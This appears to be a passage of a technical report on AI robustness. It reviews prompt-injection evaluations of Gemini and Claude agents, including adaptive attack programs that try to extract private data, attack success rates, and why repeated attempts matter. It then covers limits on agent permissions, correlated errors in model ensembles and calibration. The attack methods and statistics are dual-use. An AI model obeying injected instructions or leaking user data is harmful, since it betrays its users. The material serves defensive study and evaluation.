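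The team next ran an adaptive evaluation, in which the attack programs worked directly against each defended model. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 comparisons, which covered three programs and eight defences. In the other eight comparisons, Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gave the attack program poor feedback while leaving the model vulnerable, much as MeanSparse's zero gradients did with image attacks, so these results do not show that the defences were strong. An evaluator needs both kinds of test and should use the higher success rate.

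Gemini 2.5 was the first version developed with the fine-tuning procedure above. The table compares it with Gemini 2.0 under adaptive attacks meant to extract a passport number, with no other defence in place. Each rate is for the single best text that a program found. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 took between 1,560 and 12,519 queries.

| Setting | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
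| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. An attacker can choose the program that works best, though, and against the calendar function the best one still succeeds 94.6% of the time. The fine-tuning data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the training did carry over to a new tool against two of the three programs. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably reduced the improvement against TAP and Actor-Critic, which write in ordinary language.

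The new model looked much more robust in a fixed evaluation than in the adaptive tests. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Gemini's developers saw no noticeable loss in ordinary performance after adversarial fine-tuning, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on the LMArena leaderboard at launch, level with other top models. This score is encouraging, but a comparison with the same model without adversarial fine-tuning would be stronger evidence.

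Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's success rate in the calendar setting from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had already held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so it provided most of the protection in this case. However, Shi and colleagues consider a blanket warning against revealing private information difficult to use in a real product, because it gets in the way when a user wants the agent to share such information, for example by sending a passport number to a travel agent.

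### Attack rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports several prompt injection tests. Some use "probes", which check a tool's output before the model acts on it. The browser test uses "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the attacks for the first four tests in the table.

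| Test | Attempts allowed | Adaptive? | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 | No, fixed list | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Partly: trained on these scenarios against earlier models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
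| Coding, stronger attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained on these scenarios, for longer | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | Trained on these scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | No, attacks first developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

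These rates are not directly comparable, and even a single benchmark changes over time. When Claude Opus 5 came out, attackers' success rate against it on the competition benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate was 4.8% in the September report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Attacker strength can affect the rate far more. In the coding test without probes, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan used the stronger attacker.

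On the competition benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most others. Anthropic tested its models without injection-specific safeguards, but the other developers' models may have had some. All these figures are for finished models, so they do not show how much adversarial training contributed.

Fable 5.1's coding figures partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a classifier suspects of posing a cybersecurity risk. In the stronger coding test, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests. These included every successful attack, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the rest, since the classifier chose which requests Fable 5.1 saw. The combined figure matters more to users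 because they get both models together.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance to injections got worse in text that users paste in themselves. One plausible reason is that pasted text arrives inside the user's message, where a model has learned to follow instructions. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Fable 5.2, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

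### Why a low rate can still matter

Sending another hostile email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can afford to fail many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that resists 99% of attacks would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 independent attacks.

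Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. (The match with the 63% in the previous paragraph is a coincidence.) VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. The success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, whereas independent attempts would make success almost certain within 25.

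The reason is that successes cluster. A given attacker fails at every attempt on some tasks and succeeds repeatedly on others. In Fable 5.1's first coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded without probes. If every attempt had had that chance, 200 attempts would almost certainly have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine were never broken. In an extreme case where 1% of planted texts always worked and the rest never did, sending one randomly chosen text 100 times would still have only a 1% chance of success. Sending 100 different texts would bring the chance back up to about 63%.

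An attacker can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed, but a defender who notices the failures can block the sender. If an attacker sends a text to 1,000 agents and it has a 1% chance of working on each, the expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the successes cluster. But if the agents all run the same model, the text may work on almost none of them or almost all of them.

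Safeguards that lower an attack's success rate per attempt help most against an attacker with few tries. Against the stronger coding attacker, probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%. Over 200 attempts, however, they reduced the number of broken scenarios only from 38 to 36.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Shi and colleagues point out that formal guarantees for machine-learning models are so far limited to small models in toy settings, so large language models have no equivalent of the guaranteed radius that randomized smoothing provides. A developer can instead assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person and restrict what it can do when that happens.

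Anthropic describes any agent that can both read private data and act on the user's behalf as exposed. Removing one of these abilities protects the user even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. For example, an assistant that can read email but cannot send anything out cannot forward the inbox, no matter what instructions an attacker plants or how many times they try. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce this limit, because the model may not follow a prompt that forbids it to send email.

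Less drastic limits can keep the agent more useful. The send function might accept only addresses already in the user's contacts, or an agent that browses the open web might run without access to the user's files. Developers need to check what each function makes possible, because even one that looks harmless can leak data. In the Gemini calendar test, the agent could only edit an event's description, but the attacker had shared that event with the user, so anything the agent wrote there could leak.

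Auto mode's classifier is a less firm limit than a fixed permission because it has to classify each action as dangerous or safe and can be wrong. Approval prompts leave that decision to the user and work only if the user reads them carefully. A fixed permission requires no judgment during an attack, but it covers only the actions it restricts. For example, an email assistant that cannot send anything can still give its user a false summary because of a planted instruction.

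Fixed limits also block legitimate requests. An assistant that is allowed to write only to known contacts cannot answer a new customer. A sales team may therefore find it useless, while someone who mainly uses it to message colleagues would lose little.

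## When do ensembles reduce error?

An ensemble combines several models, most often by majority voting, which returns the answer that most of the models gave. The vote corrects one model's mistake only if enough of the others get the same input right, so the benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap.

### The ideal case

Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model makes the others no more likely to err on that question. The majority is right if three, four or five models are right:

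- three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible combinations of correct models. The three probabilities add up to 0.942, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Nine such models would cut it to 2.0%.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, for jurors rather than models. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, approaching certainty. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With five independent models that are each 40% accurate, the majority would be right only 31.7% of the time.

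If models' errors are not independent, voting can increase error even when the individual models are accurate. Suppose 101 models all answer the same 80% of questions correctly, and exactly 51 of them are wrong on each remaining question. The average model errs on about 10% of questions, but the majority vote errs on 20%. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024) gives the general bound that a majority vote can err up to twice as often as its average member.

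In practice, an ensemble's vote is rarely less accurate than its average member. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) proved in *When are ensembles really effective?* that the vote errs no more often than the average member as long as narrow majorities for a wrong answer are no more common than equally narrow majorities for the right one. This condition held on all the tasks they checked, including image recognition and film reviews. The best member may still beat the vote, since the guarantee covers only the average member.

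Theisen and colleagues also showed that, under that condition, the share of errors a vote removes cannot exceed the rate at which two members disagree, divided by their average error rate. If models err on 10% of questions but two disagree on only 3%, voting can remove at most 30% of the errors, which leaves an error rate of 7% or higher. Random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, gained much more from voting than neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly. The networks disagreed too rarely, relative to their error rate, for a vote to change much.

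### Counting effective votes

A common measure of overlap is the correlation φ between two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models err on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on the same 4% of questions. If they are both wrong on the same 10%, then φ = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.375.

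With k models and an average correlation of φ between them, the effective number of votes is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. It gives the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the average of the k correlated ones. For nine models with φ = 0.391, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.391 = 4.128, so they provide 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.95 for five models. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so adding more models with the same average correlation could never provide more than about 2.6 effective votes.

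A limit on effective votes suggests a limit on accuracy too. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derived one for a simplified case in which part of the difficulty of each question is common to all models. Even with infinitely many models and the best possible way of combining their answers, the error rate stays at:

lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

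Here a is the accuracy of each model, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve to the left of a point. ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model is right, so it differs from φ. Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.55 on medical questions. With that value and 80% accuracy, the formula gives an error rate of about 13% for infinitely many models. This removes only about a third of each model's 20% error rate, whereas infinitely many independent models would remove all of it.

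### Nine models, about two votes

The figure of 2.18 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of these three tests and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models also judged which of two chatbot replies was better on 1,000 items from RewardBench.

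Kohli estimated how well independent voters would have done by simulating votes that kept each model's pattern of errors but removed the correlations between models. On the three tests with human labels, the simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Test | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-model vote | Best single model | Simulated independent vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
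| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote beat the best single model only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items, but their shared answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

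Kohli used the right answers to identify the best single model, and a developer may not have them. The nine models' individual error rates on MNLI imply an average accuracy of 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly chosen model would be on average. Voting is therefore useful to someone who can't compare the models. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples could often do as well or better, at much lower cost, by finding the best model and using it alone.

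Kohli also tested three alternatives to plain voting. Giving more weight to accurate models raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A statistical method that infers each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, but gave the best stable result on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closing about a tenth of the gap to the simulated independent vote. A third method, which used the measured correlations directly, closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than plain voting on AlphaNLI. These methods can discount an unreliable model, but no weighting can recover the right answer when all nine models give the same wrong one.

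Ambiguous MNLI items do not explain most of the overlap. A model that disagrees with most people on those items is not clearly wrong, but the nine models still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

### How far do different models share their mistakes?

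The easiest way to build an ensemble is to ask one model the same question many times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested this with 15 fairly small open models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model cut the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. If each copy had been as likely to guess too high as too low, averaging would have cut it by 74% to 79%. The copies did not influence one another, but on any given question they tended to miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Averaging removes the scatter between answers but leaves this shared error. By the formula above, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 votes.

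Three rounds of debate among the copies reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the common error essentially unchanged. Agreement after this kind of debate is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

Using different models helps more, but they still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

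Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design agreed more. Even after allowing for this, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One plausible reason is that the questions strong models still miss often have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Buying models from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (φ = 0.60).

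The problem is worse on some tasks than on others. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined share-trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. The three models' votes were therefore equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. The 64.9% figure implies that each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so voting did not improve accuracy. The correlation may be so high partly because none of the models could predict the news that later moved share prices.

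### The ceiling on any choice among answers

A majority vote can be wrong even when one of the models has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

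A system that always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave one would score 98.4%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a general limit from this idea. Any method that returns one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The limit applies to voting, choosing a model for each question, and asking a cheap model first and an expensive one if needed, but not to a system that builds a new answer from parts of several wrong ones.

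The average correlation between models doesn't determine β, although developers often use it to decide whether to combine them. The following table shows why, with three models (A, B and C) and four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

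In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every correlation is zero. In case 1, at least one model is right on every question, so β is zero, but the majority is right only on question 1. In case 2, all the models are wrong on one question, so β is 25%, but the majority is right on the other three. The same correlations can therefore occur with different ceilings and very different voting results. Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β for any group of three or more models.

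Chen measured β with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Models | Questions | Average correlation | Best single model | All models wrong (β) | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 0.53 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 0.27 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0.25 | 84.6% | 0% | 100% |

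The programming and science tests had almost the same average correlation, but all models failed together on 7.9% of the programming problems and on none of the science questions. In mathematics, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of questions, and the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high. These rates are based on few joint failures (17 in mathematics and five in programming), so their exact sizes are uncertain.

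The 100% ceiling in science is partly due to the multiple-choice format. With 52 models and a short list of options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck or through bad reasoning. When Chen asked some of the same science questions without the options, every model was wrong on 10 of 79, or 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make an ensemble look more promising than it would be in open-ended use.

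Reaching the ceiling is difficult because the system has to identify which model is right on each question. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen trained a program to choose a model for each question, but it closed only about 9% of that gap, too little to distinguish from zero. Three stronger versions did no better. One of them, a language model given a description of each candidate's strengths, sent every question to the same model. When the best models disagree, the wording of a question evidently gives little indication of which one will be right.

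Developers can estimate Chen's limit before they build an ensemble by running all the candidate models on a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often the models fail together. If the limit is only slightly above the best model's score, no voting or selection scheme will improve accuracy enough to justify running the extra models.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Like correlated errors, differences in quality between members can limit an ensemble's accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On a hard test, the vote was on average 10 percentage points worse, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity did help when the models had similar accuracy. Groups of three different models beat three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points,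 and did so in all 60 random splits of the data. On the mathematics test, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern in their estimation task. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% relative to teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

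A good selection method therefore has to weigh accuracy against overlap. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one that provides the most new information about the right answer, given those already chosen. They tested this with 12 models on medical exam questions rewritten as yes-or-no questions. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A simpler rule that penalised overlap between answers added weak models too early, including one with 66.8% accuracy, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one typical run, so the five chosen models improved on it by less than a percentage point.

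*Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) reports the same two kinds of failure in systems where one model summarizes the others' answers. Choosing models only for accuracy missed useful combinations, and choosing them only for diversity added poor answers that made the summary worse.

These selection methods need questions with known answers from the task at hand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure diversity without such questions. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies of two models together, as a zip program would. The more space this saves, the more structure the two replies share. After correcting for length and for the mix of characters, they selected the most varied groups of five models and tested them on ten unrelated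 sets of questions. Under majority vote, these groups gave modestly fewer wrong answers than random groups of similar accuracy (11.4 against 12.7 per 100 questions), without needing extra models. They also gave slightly more right answers (72.4 against 71.6), and the remaining questions had no majority.

Sometimes the second model acts as a checker, and the dangerous case is a false claim that both models accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate of such cases into two parts:

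both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between those errors. If both rates are 10% and ρ is 0.36, both models accept 4.2% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 7% reduces it to 2.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal signals. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the signals another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

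Developers must also choose a voting rule. If approving faulty code does more harm than rejecting sound code, a developer might require four votes out of five for approval. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to show that the best threshold depends on how the errors correlate as well as on the harm each kind of error does. For example, suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and all three must approve the code. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of faults get through, but if they all miss the same faults, 10% get through.

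### Noise and blur

Ensembles have a better record on images with accidental damage, such as noise, blur or fog, which is a form of distribution shift. A separate RobustBench leaderboard tests this on damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. An ensemble of pruned networks (with 95% of their weights removed) ranks first, with 92.78% accuracy. A single network trained and pruned in a similar way scores 90.94%, so the ensemble makes about a fifth fewer errors. In a second pair of entries, whose networks use a more compact kind of weight, the ensemble improves accuracy by nearly the same amount, from 88.32% to 90.15%. Accuracy on undamaged images barely changes in either pair.

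A single network trained on deliberately varied and noisy images ties for first place on the leaderboard at 92.78%, which shows that a top score does not require an ensemble. A network with no special training scores 73.46%, so better training accounts for most of the improvement and the ensemble adds a couple of points. The newest entries date from 2022, and the balance may differ for current models.

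### Deliberate attack

An attacker looks for inputs on which an ensemble's members fail together, so their failure rates on ordinary inputs are a poor guide to how often the ensemble will fail under attack. The search often succeeds because models trained on similar data rely on similar patterns. An image that fools one model then has a good chance of fooling the others, even if the attacker has never had access to them.

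The linear classifier from the discussion of adversarial training shows how this works. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of several such classifiers. The average is itself a linear score, and its weights are the averages of the members' weights. An attacker who can change each input by ε can lower it by at most:

largest drop in the ensemble's score = ε × (sum of the sizes of the averaged weights)

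If all members have learned the same weights, an attack causes as large a drop as it would for one model. If some members have a positive weight where others have a negative one, the weights partly cancel and the drop is smaller. Diversity can therefore help against attacks only to the extent that the members rely on different patterns.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote withstands every permitted change to an input if more than half of its members do so individually and agree on the answer. This gives developers a reason to make the members robust first. The paper also notes that committees of models have made automated judges harder to manipulate through prompt injection. That is plausible when the injected text works on only some of the members, but an attacker who can test texts against the whole committee can look for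 one that works on most of them.

Researchers have repeatedly claimed that an ensemble could make ordinary networks robust without adversarial training, but these claims have mostly failed under adaptive evaluation, which uses attacks designed for the specific defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a prominent example that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several versions of each image. The defence had done well against a standard set of attacks, but it lost most of its apparent robustness under adaptive ones. Its randomness and its method of combining predictions had hidden useful gradients from the standard attacks without removing the weaknesses. An early version of the paper overstated the failure because a programming error let the attack exceed its limit. The corrected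 version includes results from a second team and still finds that little robustness remains.

Randomized smoothing also combines many predictions, but its guarantee has held up because it is proved from the properties of the added noise, without assuming that errors in the votes are independent. Developers need to test other ensembles by attacking the complete system, including the step that combines the votes.

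## Can a system tell when to hand a decision to a person?

With selective prediction, a system passes a case to a person when it estimates that its output is too likely to be wrong. This can prevent a wrong answer even when every model in an ensemble is wrong and voting cannot recover the right one. Developers base the estimate on the model's own probabilities, on disagreement among several models, or on how far the input differs from the training data.

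### Where confidence figures come from

An image classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, so the simplest confidence figure is the probability of the label it chooses. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so developers often correct for length. Chatbot users rarely see these numbers, but they can ask the model how sure it is or notice that it hedges. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

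Disagreement among separately trained models can indicate why a prediction is uncertain, which a single probability cannot. Suppose five networks read the same patient's scan and put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, 85%, 60%, 30% and 20%. The average is 57%, and the wide spread suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to read such a scan. If all five had given 57%, the more likely explanation would be that the scan itself is ambiguous. More training data could narrow the spread, but it would not make an ambiguous scan clear.

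Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right than it looks, because models share many errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models predict whether a coding agent would complete each of 100 software tasks. In predictions made before the agent started work, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

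### Calibration and ranking

Evaluators check a model's calibration by sorting its outputs into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. In a calibrated model, the two match in every band. The table shows this comparison for the 87 open problems in geometric analysis that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempted in the study by Khaitan and colleagues.

| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
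| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

A calibrated model would have solved about 22 of the 42 problems in the first row. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each band weighted by its number of cases. Here it is 51 percentage points.

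The order of the confidence figures matters more than their size when deciding which cases to hand over. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence offers no reason to hand over one case rather than another. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and ChatGPT's forecasts scored 0.71.

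Developers can often repair bad calibration by rescaling a model's confidence estimates using cases with known answers, but poor ranking is harder to fix because rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, rescaling reduced the expected calibration error of its success estimates from 0.42 to 0.01. The estimates still ranked the code poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.58, so a manager using them to pick out the bad code would have done little better than chance.

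### How well current language models do

Results vary widely by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed on every four-choice question and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105), though a single volunteer is only a rough guide to human performance. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser.

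Models that reason at length before answering may be better calibrated. Michael and colleagues tested five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models on predicting a person's age at death. The reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Accuracy was about equal, so nearly all of the difference in calibration came from the chat models' higher confidence.

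Even when a model's average confidence is close to its average accuracy, its confidence in a particular answer may be of little use to an operator. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested whether models can identify an author's age, found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was correct or predicted this in the wrong direction. It mainly indicated which model had produced the answer. The same stated confidence can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. In a chart-reading test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%.

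Models are especially overconfident when they judge long pieces of work. After reviewing finished code, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues predicted average success rates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating reduced the gap. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it also seemed to help them rank good code above bad, though with 100 tasks this could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount.

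Part of the problem comes from later training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until developers train them to follow instructions and please users, which makes calibration worse even when it raises accuracy. The chat format also contributes. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore gives a more realistic confidence estimate without retraining.

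Developers rarely publish the calibration results an operator would need. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Some newer tests reward models for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it falls when the model declines instead of guessing. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, so a low rate evidently does not require broad knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

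### Fewer answers, fewer errors

A system that uses selective prediction answers when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard terms. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, which is the error rate when answers are either right or wrong. Lowering the threshold usually reduces both coverage and selective risk.

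How much a system gains by handing uncertain decisions to a person depends on how it scores uncertainty. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared several scores for small language models on school science questions. When the model Qwen-7B answered the 80% of questions on which its average token probability was highest, 36.9% of its answers were wrong. When the score came from asking the same model to check its answers, 27.1% of the answers in the top-scoring 80% were wrong. The choice of score mattered much more when at most 10% of answers could be wrong. The system could then answer 0.9% of the questions using token probabilities and 46.3% using self-checking.

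Self-checking helped less on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When Qwen-7B answered 80% of these questions, self-checking cut its error rate from 44.4% to 39.5%, but using the answer's total probability, without correcting for length, cut it to 37.5%. A developer therefore has to compare the scores on the task the system will perform.

### A threshold with a guarantee

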